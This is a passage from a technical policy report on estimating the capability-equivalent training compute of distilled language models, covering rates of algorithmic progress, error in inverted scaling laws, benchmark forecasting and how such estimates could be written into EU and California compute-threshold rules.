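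Comparing with the developer's own recipe isolates the teacher's contribution most directly, because it shows what that company would have needed without a teacher. But only the company has the data to fit that curve, so it could claim to have a better recipe that it keeps secret. Companies also differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models to their training compute, release period and developer, and converted each developer's advantage into a compute multiplier. Compared with small developers, Microsoft used its compute 60.5 times more efficiently and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Their coefficient for Meta works out at about 4.8. On those figures, the student's equivalent would be 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP if DeepSeek had made it and 2.1 × 10²² FLOP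 if Microsoft had.

The DeepSeek estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with no advantage. Models from a single company also differ in efficiency, so an assessor who asked for "the company's own recipe" would still have to choose among several. Among the major developers, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, after allowing for developer and release period.

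Using an average of recent models avoids that choice and needs no new training runs, since the scores already exist. But the average depends heavily on which models are included. In the same dataset, 770 entries are versions of 211 base models, so a base model that many people have fine-tuned counts many times. A few inefficiently trained models would also raise every student's equivalent, even if the students stayed the same.

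### How fast the required compute falls

The difference between a frozen recipe and a current one depends on the pace of progress, which researchers have estimated in several ways. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, and let each model's effective parameters and effective data grow exponentially with its release date. If effective parameters double every T₁ months and effective data every T₂ months, effective compute doubles every 1/(1/T₁ + 1/T₂) months, which they estimated to be 8.4 months.

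*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded, uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Its model is

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the recipe. The team estimated k from three Llama families, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, and then measured how fast b rose among leading undistilled models. A yearly rise of Δb cuts the required compute by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, that is about 6.

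Other researchers ran experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the savings to 2023 training budgets. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

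Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses the most direct method. For each score on a general index, Scher found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and fitted a line through them over time. Ho reviewed most of this work in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and added a personal best guess that includes improvements made after pre-training.

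| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute for the same performance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Controlled runs, 2019–2025 recipes | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | Depends on scale |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores of published models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
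| Epoch AI, best guess | Judgement based on earlier estimates | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) or 60-fold (weighted mean) | 2 to 200 |

The ranges differ in kind, and some have widened. With updated data, Epoch AI now puts the 95% interval for the 2.7-fold estimate at 1.5 to 64. An official who relied on a single document could get very different numbers depending on which one it was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3-fold to 60-fold and concludes that compute thresholds must fall as efficiency rises.

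Shifting the reference year by two years multiplies or divides an equivalent by 9 if progress is 3-fold a year, and by 100 if it is 10-fold. For the example student, starting from the Llama 2 figure, this gives:

| Reference year | Progress of 3-fold a year | Progress of 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2023 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| 2025 | 3.0 × 10²² | 2.7 × 10²¹ |

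At the faster rate, a 2021 recipe would put this small student above the line at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a 2025 recipe would put it far below the line for general-purpose models. The student would drop below that lower line after 11 months at 3-fold progress and after 5 months at 10-fold. Naming only the recipe's calendar year is therefore too imprecise, because at 10-fold progress, recipes from January and December of the same year differ more than eightfold in the compute they require.

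Both 2025 figures are also lower than the 9.6 × 10²² FLOP that the student's developer used. With either one, Barnett's formula would return a negative reuse share because the developer trained the student with older methods than the reference recipe uses, not because the teacher did harm. This difference in methods can completely hide a teacher's help.

### Gains that vary with scale, data and task

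The table treats M as one number that grows steadily with time, but a better recipe can save a large developer much more than a small one. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls as K₁ × C^(−a) under an old recipe and as K₂ × C^(−b) under a new one. Setting the two equal gives the saving:

M = (K₁/K₂)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

where C is the compute the old recipe needs. If a and b are equal, C drops out and everyone saves the same proportion. If b is larger, the saving grows with scale. With a = 0.07 and b = 0.10, it doubles for every tenfold increase in compute.

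Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one target loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated a 352-fold saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. All the other improvements they counted added a combined factor of only 2.6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts that 2.6 to about 9% a year, which would change the student's compute equivalent by less than a fifth in two years.

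The extrapolation is bold, since the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Ho notes that it spans about five orders of magnitude and that the project was short of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that a single multiplier is the wrong model but suggests another explanation for the pattern. Developers were building ever larger models, so they may have found methods that suit large models. If so, they might find more savings for small models during a period of flat budgets.

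The choice of starting point matters as much as scale. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger Transformers that send each token through only part of the network. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it is a constant factor of two when measured against Transformers that use the whole network. Llama 2 is a Transformer that Meta trained after the Chinchilla result, so an assessor who updated its curve by 2.7-fold a year would credit later recipes with two large improvements that Llama 2 already had.

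Much of the remaining progress is in the training text. In Patel and Han's experiment, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and moving from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these savings would give 44-fold, but the measured joint rate of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach's team saw a similar shortfall with a different set of innovations, which together cut compute 7.9-fold instead of the expected 21.7-fold. So an assessor can't update an old recipe by multiplying the gains that developers report for each new technique.

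Better text also helps only with some tasks. The Pile, a later collection, did worse than its 2019 predecessor on Patel and Han's benchmarks, probably because it contains so many patents, legal opinions and scientific papers. Mertens and colleagues estimated that progress shared across the industry reduced the compute needed by 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro and 11-fold on hard mathematics between their first and last release periods. All of the MMLU-Pro gain appears by the middle period.

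According to Epoch AI, training models to reason at length may improve results on tests such as GPQA and MATH by as much as a further 10-fold increase in training compute would, so a reference recipe has to specify whether it includes this step. Including it would lower the capability-equivalent compute of DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student on science tests from about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to roughly 2 × 10²⁴, below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

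Even two recipes from one company can differ in how much capability they gain from extra compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, k is 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which changes the estimate of yearly progress from 4-fold to 20-fold. If a student is 0.2 units more capable than a reference model, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, its compute equivalent is 2.7 times the reference model's compute on the Llama 2 slope and 5.3 times on the Llama 3.1 slope. The researchers could not explain the difference between the slopes and trusted the Llama 3.1 figure less.

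### The dispute over catch-up progress

An assessor who updates a reference curve for a small student needs the rate of catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's abilities falls. Scher argues that this rate is far above the usual figure of 3-fold.

The method is easy to follow but sensitive to individual models. Each line is fitted to only a handful of points, and because the method selects the model with the least training compute at each level, one underestimated compute figure can determine the trend. At one score, the fitted fall in compute was about 30,000-fold a year. In another example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. That is an annual rate of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, and nobody believes that methods improved so fast. Ho also suspects that developers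 tune newer models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Still, Ho's guess of 10-fold is much closer to Scher's median than to the 2024 estimate.

Steven Byrnes takes the opposite view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critique from February 2026. His main argument against the 2.7-fold figure is a thought experiment in which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. Developers switch to Transformers in 2018, then spend seven years building larger ones without inventing anything. A method that attributes improvement to time would record another tenfold gain, although the algorithms had not changed. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 probably total less than 10-fold, or around 30% a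 year.

Byrnes also suspects double-counting in the guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that progress is about 4-fold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their peak speed that it achieves drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then bring the share back to 60%. If the company records this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it has counted the same improvement twice. A third figure, the 3-fold yearly improvement reported in *The Price of Progress* (2025), is for the cost of running models, and Byrnes attributes most of it to distillation. It shouldn't be used to update a training curve.

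As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 seven years later at about 1/600 of the cost. Byrnes tentatively attributes 6-fold of the saving to cheaper hardware, 5-fold to better learning methods, 2.5-fold to engineering optimisations and 8-fold to better data. Hardware prices and most of these optimisations affect the cost but not the number of operations. Leaving them out gives a 40-fold reduction in FLOP, or 1.7-fold a year, close to Patel and Han's 1.57. Byrnes wrote the piece quickly and reports no experience of training language models, so the breakdown is only a plausible guess.

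Byrnes's objection to the scale effect is weaker for equivalents than for forecasts. If a Transformer needs 352 times less compute than an LSTM at some scale, a student's equivalent differs by that factor between the two curves, whatever the cause is called. But the assessor can't turn the factor into a yearly rate and apply it to recipes that are all Transformers. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to count. Scher's fast rate includes reasoning, better data and help from existing models, while Byrnes's slow rate covers only the learning method. To choose between them, an assessor must first decide whether the from-scratch developer may use text written by another model.

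### When the reference models also had teachers

Suppose the reference models were trained partly on model-written text, and this made each unit of their compute worth m units of ordinary training. A student whose equivalent is A on a clean curve would then have an equivalent of only A/m on theirs. For the example student, A is 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. If m is 2.8, its equivalent falls to 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, exactly what its developer used. The teacher would appear to have contributed nothing, because the reference models also benefited from model-written text.

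This problem already arises with recent models. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) contrasts Llama 2, trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Synthetic text is now common enough in pre-training that an Nvidia researcher's lecture, *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), is devoted to it. A model can be open about its data and still have this problem. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that distillation was part of the training pipeline for Olmo 3, an open model that might seem an obvious reference.

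Of the four candidates, the developer's own recipe and the average of recent models are the most likely to already include gains from other models. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the things that make up a company's advantage, and Microsoft, which has the largest multiplier of the developers mentioned above, trained its Phi models largely on synthetic text. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute that major developers needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, fell 50-fold, from 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 2.5 × 10²¹ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by trimming a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left with the original as its teacher. The smaller figure appears to cover only the retraining.

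The same problem affects the yearly rates. Hoffmann's models and Llama 2 are old enough that their training data contained almost no model-written text, so distillation has little effect on the two curves used so far for the example student. But if an assessor updates those curves with a published rate of catch-up that is partly based on distilled models, the teacher's effect enters the curves. Ho explains that researchers usually count only the small model's compute, which makes a distilled model look like a large gain in efficiency.

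Nobody knows how large m is. Epoch AI weakly concludes from patchy evidence that distillation can give a several-fold saving across a broad range of tasks. For DeepSeek's Qwen-based students, the saving was several-fold on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models and still finds 6-fold a year, which is one reason Ho doubts that data and distillation explain everything. But the paper could exclude only models whose developers disclosed the distillation.

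The reference recipe for capability-equivalent compute should exclude model-written text, because a developer who trained on it would be relying on a teacher whose own training isn't counted. A recipe that includes such text is the right one for forecasting how soon competitors will catch up, since developers in 2026 normally train on it.

### What a clean reference would take

A clean reference would be a published set of models, all trained by one recipe at several scales, on text whose origin the developer has documented. Patel and Han's experiment comes closest. They used one tokenizer, looked for the best model size at each of five compute budgets, and repeated the runs behind their scaling curves at least three times with different random starting points. But their largest runs used about a ten-thousandth of the example student's compute, and they warn that their data gains may shrink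 in larger models. A reference set would have to reach at least 10²⁴ FLOP to place the student without extrapolation. Its developer should also release the models themselves, so that assessors can run new tests on them under the same conditions as on any student.

The training text is the hardest part to choose, because it can hardly be both up to date and free of model output. Pages collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contain little model output, but using only those pages gives up some of the recent progress in data. A reasonable compromise is to train the same current model design on three collections: the old pages as they were, the old pages filtered with today's tools, and a current mixture that includes synthetic text. The gap between the first two curves would show the benefit of better filtering. The gap between the second and third would give a rough estimate of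 m, but it would also include the benefit of newer human writing.

The cost is moderate for runs up to 10²⁴ FLOP. At the rental price assumed earlier for the student's training run, a dollar buys about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Fifteen runs at each of 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, to find the best sizes and measure random variation, would cost just under $200,000. Single runs at 10²³ and 10²⁴ would bring the total to about $1.4 million per collection, or around $4 million for all three, before salaries and failed runs. One run at the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ would add $11 million, and one at California's threshold of 10²⁶ would add $110 million.

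In a November 2025 essay listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that the debate over AI-driven software progress needs larger experiments of this general kind. University groups have the skills to run them but rarely the hardware, while AI companies have both and already train such series for their own planning. But the companies would have an interest in the result, because a more efficient reference lowers the compute equivalent of every student model they make. The European Commission is a more natural sponsor. Its Joint Research Centre already commissions work on measuring capabilities, and a few million dollars is small next to the cost of the models the Commission regulates. Any sponsor would probably have to stop at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ and extrapolate to the 10²⁶ thresholds in California and New York.

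## How large the error is

A model's capability-equivalent compute has some error even with an agreed reference recipe. The assessor measures the student's performance imperfectly and fits the reference curve to a limited number of models. Both errors grow when the assessor uses the curve to infer compute from performance.

### Why reading the curve backwards magnifies errors

On the curve that Hoffmann's team published, ten times more compute lowers a model's loss only from 1.96 to 1.88. Because the curve is this flat, a developer planning a training run can misjudge the compute by a factor of two and the predicted loss will shift by less than 0.03. But an assessor has to estimate compute from loss, so an error of 0.08 in the loss becomes a tenfold error in compute.

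The inverse formula gives the exact sensitivity. It was

C = 6 × (K/(L − E))^((α+β)/(αβ))

where L − E is the reducible loss, the part that more compute could remove. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

dC/C = −((α+β)/(αβ)) × d(L − E)/(L − E)

A 1% fall in the reducible loss raises the capability-equivalent compute by about 6.5%. The multiplier is the exponent of the inverse formula, which is about 6.5 with the constants used so far.

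The reducible loss is a small part of the loss the assessor measures. For the example student it is 0.27 out of 1.96, so a 1% error in the whole loss is a 7% error in the reducible part and changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.6. A measured loss of 1.94 instead of 1.96 would raise the estimate from 2.7 × 10²³ to 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and a loss of 1.98 would lower it to 1.7 × 10²³. The same error has a larger effect as models improve and their loss approaches E. For a model with a loss of 1.80, an error of 0.02 could multiply the estimate by 3.7.

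Nobody can measure E directly, because no model's loss reaches it. Raising E from 1.69 to 1.72 while holding the other constants fixed would more than double the student's capability-equivalent compute.

### The refitted constants

The constants used so far come from a faulty fit. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of the original training runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. They found that the original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion training tokens. They also found that the fitting software had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The average was so small that the software stopped before finding the best constants.

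Stopping early also made the original fit look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that one exponent lay between 0.454 and 0.455, but an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their constants also implied that Chinchilla should have been trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. The team had used 20, which is close to what the refit gives.

The refitted law is

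L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it changes the example considerably. The reducible loss at 1.96 is now 0.143, about half the earlier value. The cheapest matching model has about 95 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. At the student's own size there is no answer. The size term for 8 billion parameters is 0.173, so the loss of an ordinary model of that size can't fall below 1.99 however much text it sees.

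| Constants | Predicted loss of an ordinary model (8 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens) | Lowest possible loss at 8 billion parameters | Student's equivalent, any size (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 2.01 | 1.86 | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| Original, before rounding | 2.00 | 1.87 | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Refit, 240 runs | 2.06 | 1.99 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Refit, all 245 runs | 2.10 | 2.07 | About 10²⁵ |

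The last two rows differ only in whether the fit includes five training runs. Besiroglu's team left these out of the main fit because they had unusually high losses and fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. Leaving them out is sensible when judging a student with 250 tokens per parameter, but including them multiplies the student's capability-equivalent compute by ten and brings it to the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

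An assessor can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing an ordinary model alongside the student. For example, the assessor could train an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens by the reference recipe, without a teacher, and measure both models on the same text. At the rental price assumed earlier, the training run would cost about $110,000. A loss near 2.01 for the ordinary model would favour the old constants for that text, and one near 2.06 would favour the refit. If the student's loss is 0.05 lower than the ordinary model's, its equivalent compute is 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP on the old constants and about 2 × 10²³ on the refit. The two curves disagree mainly about the absolute level of loss, and much less about how much compute a given improvement takes.

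This may be why *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found the team's practical advice sound despite the faults. The advice is about how to divide a budget between model size and data, and that division doesn't depend on E.

### Beyond the largest reference run

A reference curve is most reliable between the models used to fit it. Beyond the largest of them, the assessor relies on the formula having the right shape. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a modified formula, reports that the Chinchilla formula's error was roughly three to seven times larger for models far outside the fitted range than for models inside it.

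Even with the right formula, the data may not determine the constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the usual formula in the usual way to four published sets of training runs, including Chinchilla's and Llama 3's. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. The true ranges may be wider, since the search could have missed more extreme curves.

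Better software would remove only part of this ambiguity. The standard method left the quantity it minimises 2% to 180% above the lowest possible value. But in an artificial dataset built to be ambiguous, two curves within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the range of predictions from all near-best fits instead of a single curve.

This warning clearly applies to the example student. The largest Chinchilla run in the data used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so an equivalent of 2.7 × 10²³ is 90 times as large and one of 10²⁴ is about 330 times as large. The benchmark estimates are safer in this respect because all three of the student's benchmark equivalents lie within the range of compute used to train the Llama 2 models, 8.4 × 10²² to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

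Leaving out the largest reference model and predicting its score tests how well extrapolation works. A line through the two smaller Llama 2 models predicts that the 70-billion-parameter model will score 77% on MMLU, but it scored 68.9%. Using the same line to estimate compute from that actual score gives 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what Meta used, even though the extrapolation covers only a factor of 5.4 in compute.

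For the strongest models, extrapolation is often unavoidable because developers no longer publish their compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, say such reporting is unusual. They found that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models to have given details of its training methods or of how it divided its compute. The largest reference run in these examples is the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Any equivalent near the 10²⁶ FLOP thresholds of California and New York therefore depends on extrapolation or on an outsider's guess at a competitor's compute. An error in that guess matters less than an error in a score because it isn't magnified. If every reference model used twice the assumed compute, the equivalent would also double.

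### How well compute predicts benchmark scores

Researchers disagree about whether benchmark scores follow compute closely enough to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why multiple-choice scores are harder to predict than loss. It covers five model families and twelve benchmarks, with training compute up to about 10²³ FLOP. On one science benchmark, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Comparing that probability with those of the wrong options reduced the share to 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

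The wrong options make the score harder to predict. A larger model may raise the probability of the right answer from 30% to 35%, but if it also raises that of a tempting wrong answer from 25% to 40%, it gets the question wrong. The correlations are for individual questions, so they don't show how far off a forecast of the total score would be. They suggest, though, that an assessor with access to a model's probabilities should record those probabilities as well as the score.

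*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pre-training loss fell. On the other tasks, scores were noisy or erratic, stayed flat, got worse, or jumped suddenly. The paper's standard is strict. It requires a straight line after a simple transformation, so a task with a sharp S-shaped rise fails. But the paper also found that trends depended on the test setup. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

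The choice of text matters especially for distilled students. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have similar abilities even if their size, architecture or tokenizer differs, provided that the pre-training data stays the same. A student trained on a teacher's answers doesn't meet that condition, so an assessor can't use a rule fitted to ordinary models to predict the student's benchmark scores from its loss, or its loss from its scores.

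Other studies report much better forecasts. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They first predicted a larger model's loss on the correct answers from its size and training data, then predicted its score from that loss. Predicting the score in a single step produced errors of over 30 points.

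Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, came to the opposite conclusion about the number of steps. The Apple team trained 130 models and fitted

−log(score) = A/C^α

for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, after correcting multiple-choice scores for guessing. They found that this direct law extrapolated better than a two-step one. The two results may be compatible, because the Apple team used a different formula and tried to predict models only a few times larger than those in the fit.

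*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), from Stanford University, deals with tests on which small models score almost zero. Its method gives models varying amounts of extra information about each question, so that even weak models get some answers right and a trend appears.

| Study | Largest run in the fit (FLOP) | Runs predicted | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 6 × 10²¹ | Up to 6.7 times larger | 2.0 on average over 12 benchmarks, 5.6 on GSM8K |
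| Bhagia and colleagues | About 2 × 10²¹ | About 80 and 200 times larger | About 4 on average over 8 tasks, under 2 on four of them |
| *Hinted Scaling Laws*, standard method | 10²⁰ | 1,000 times larger | 13 on GSM8K |
| *Hinted Scaling Laws*, with hints | 10²⁰ | 1,000 times larger | Under 3 on GSM8K |

Extrapolation distance alone doesn't explain these errors. When the Stanford researchers added models with up to 10²² FLOP to the standard fit, its prediction was still off by 12 points at ten times that scale. The Apple team's predictions on GSM8K were more accurate over a similar distance, possibly because a tenth of its training text was worked mathematics, which would have let small models solve some of the problems. Bhagia's team also chose tasks that suited the method, leaving out two on which the small models' results were too noisy.

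The Stanford team's standard curve predicted about 13% for a model that scored 25.9%. A curve that forecasts too little progress overestimates the compute needed to reach a given score, so the equivalents it gives are too high.

The effect of an error of a few points depends on the slope of the reference curve. On the Llama 2 lines used earlier, a 4-point error changes the student's equivalent compute by a factor of about 1.2 on GSM8K, 1.5 on MMLU and up to 1.8 on HumanEval.

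Small tests add sampling error. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the student's score of 20% has a standard error of 3.1 points, and the 95% range runs from about 14% to 26%. That range corresponds to 9 × 10²² to 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, before allowing for any error in the curve.

### How direct counting compares

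Estimates of a model's actual training compute are far more precise than estimates of its capability-equivalent compute. Erben's team compared 23 pairs of estimates, one based on hardware and running time and the other on the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The team proposes reporting their geometric mean, which would typically differ from each estimate by a factor of about 1.18. They also cite earlier work in which the two methods never differed by more than a factor of two.

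The rule of six operations per parameter per token works well even for very large models. For the largest Llama 3.1, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation.

Erben and colleagues argue that errors of this size are tolerable because compute thresholds are usually set an order of magnitude apart. They also suggest estimating compute from benchmark scores to find developers who may have under-reported it. A rough estimate is good enough to decide whom to investigate, but a rule that assigned duties based on capability-equivalent compute would need to state the estimate's error.

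### Combining the errors into an interval

Because errors in an equivalent multiply, they are easiest to combine as logarithms. If each source of error could make the estimate wrong by a factor f in either direction, and the sources are independent, the combined factor is

F = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …))

For the example student's equivalent from loss, three factors are reasonable:

- An error of 0.02 in the measured loss gives a factor of about 1.65.
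- The choice among well-fitting curves gives about 3.7, the square root of 14, since 14 was the narrowest spread between the lowest and highest curves that Mlodozeniec and Frei found.
- The compute of the reference runs gives about 1.4.

The combined error is a factor of 4.2, only slightly more than the factor of 3.7 from the reference curve alone. An assessor should therefore improve the reference curve before measuring the student's loss more precisely.

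| Estimate | Central value (FLOP) | Interval (FLOP) | Against 10²³ | Against 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct count of the student's own compute | 9.6 × 10²² | 6.9 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²³ | Straddles | Below |
| Equivalent, original constants | 2.7 × 10²³ | 6.4 × 10²² to 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Straddles | Below |
| Equivalent, refitted constants | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²³ to 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below |

If the errors are not independent, F is too small. In the worst case, all three push the same way and the factors multiply to 8.6. Even then, both equivalents stay below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, though the refitted one only just does, at 8.6 × 10²⁴. The student is far enough below the threshold that this conclusion is fairly safe despite the wide interval. The direct count has a much narrower interval, but its central value is only 4% below 10²³, so it can't establish which side of 10²³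 the student is on.

These intervals hold only for the stated recipe, and changing the recipe can shift an interval by more than its width. They also leave out differences between subjects, which would remain even with more careful measurement.

When an interval straddles a threshold, the model could be on either side, but one side can still be more likely. If the factor of 4.2 covers 95% of the possible values and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then with the original constants, the student's equivalent has about a 91% chance of exceeding 10²³. That would meet a more-likely-than-not standard but not a 95% confidence standard. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which standard applies and who must meet it.

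Better evidence could put the whole interval above 10²³ FLOP if it brought the combined factor below 2.7. Reducing the curve's contribution from a factor of 3.7 to a factor of 2 would be enough, because the combined factor would then be 2.5 and the interval would start at 1.1 × 10²³. The reference runs at 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP proposed earlier might achieve this, since the assessor would no longer have to extrapolate the curve to reach the student.

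## Writing equivalence into a rule

An estimate that the example student has a 91% probability of exceeding 10²³ FLOP has no legal effect until a law gives it one. Legislators can use the estimate to determine whether the law applies, or to shift the burden of proof to the developer. They can also skip the estimate and apply a standard discount to every distilled model, or keep the ordinary compute count and use the estimate only to check it. California's legislature considered a version of the first option in 2024 and dropped it within four months.

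### Four legal forms

An automatic trigger imposes duties on every model whose capability-equivalent compute exceeds the threshold. Officials have no discretion, so the rule must specify in advance everything that can affect the estimate, including the recipe, its date, the tests and the fitted constants. Otherwise, two competent assessors can reach opposite conclusions. Changing the recipe's date from 2023 to 2025 takes the example student from above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models to below it.

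A rebuttable presumption starts from the same comparison but lets the developer challenge the result with evidence. The EU already does this for models whose counted training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A presumption suits an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of four, because the developer holds much of the evidence that would narrow the error, such as training records and the student model's token probabilities.

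A fixed discount lowers the threshold by a set factor for any model that learned from another model. Applying it requires establishing that the model was trained this way, but doesn't require testing the model.

If a rule uses capability-equivalent compute only to check declared compute, the student model's legal status still depends on the ordinary compute count. Officials compare the declared figure with the equivalent and open an inquiry if the gap is suspiciously large.

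| Legal form | What officials compare | Result at 10²³ FLOP | Result at 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Equivalent of 2.7 × 10²³ with the threshold | Covered | Not covered |
| Rebuttable presumption | The same | Covered unless the developer disproves it | Not covered |
| Tenfold discount | Own compute of 9.6 × 10²² with a tenth of the threshold | Covered | Not covered |
| Check on declared compute | Equivalent with declared compute, a ratio of 2.8 | Not covered, possible inquiry | Not covered, possible inquiry |

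*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, argues that an ordinary compute threshold should only trigger further scrutiny, because training compute doesn't track every risk. The argument is stronger for a threshold based on capability-equivalent compute, which is much less precise than a count of the compute used in training. Crossing such a threshold could reasonably oblige a developer to evaluate its model and report the results, but it would be a poor basis for banning the model.

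### California's performance clause

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. To prevent harms such as mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks costing at least $500 million, the bill required developers of "covered models" to write safety protocols and to be able to shut their models down. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance on benchmarks" in common use. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this extension in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*.

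The first version placed the words "in 2024" after the compute figure, which made the bill appear to cover only models trained that year. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, explains that the words were left over from drafting and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. By the 16 May version, the performance clause had its own date, which served to fix the level of ability it described. Without that date, the comparison model would have improved every year along with training methods.

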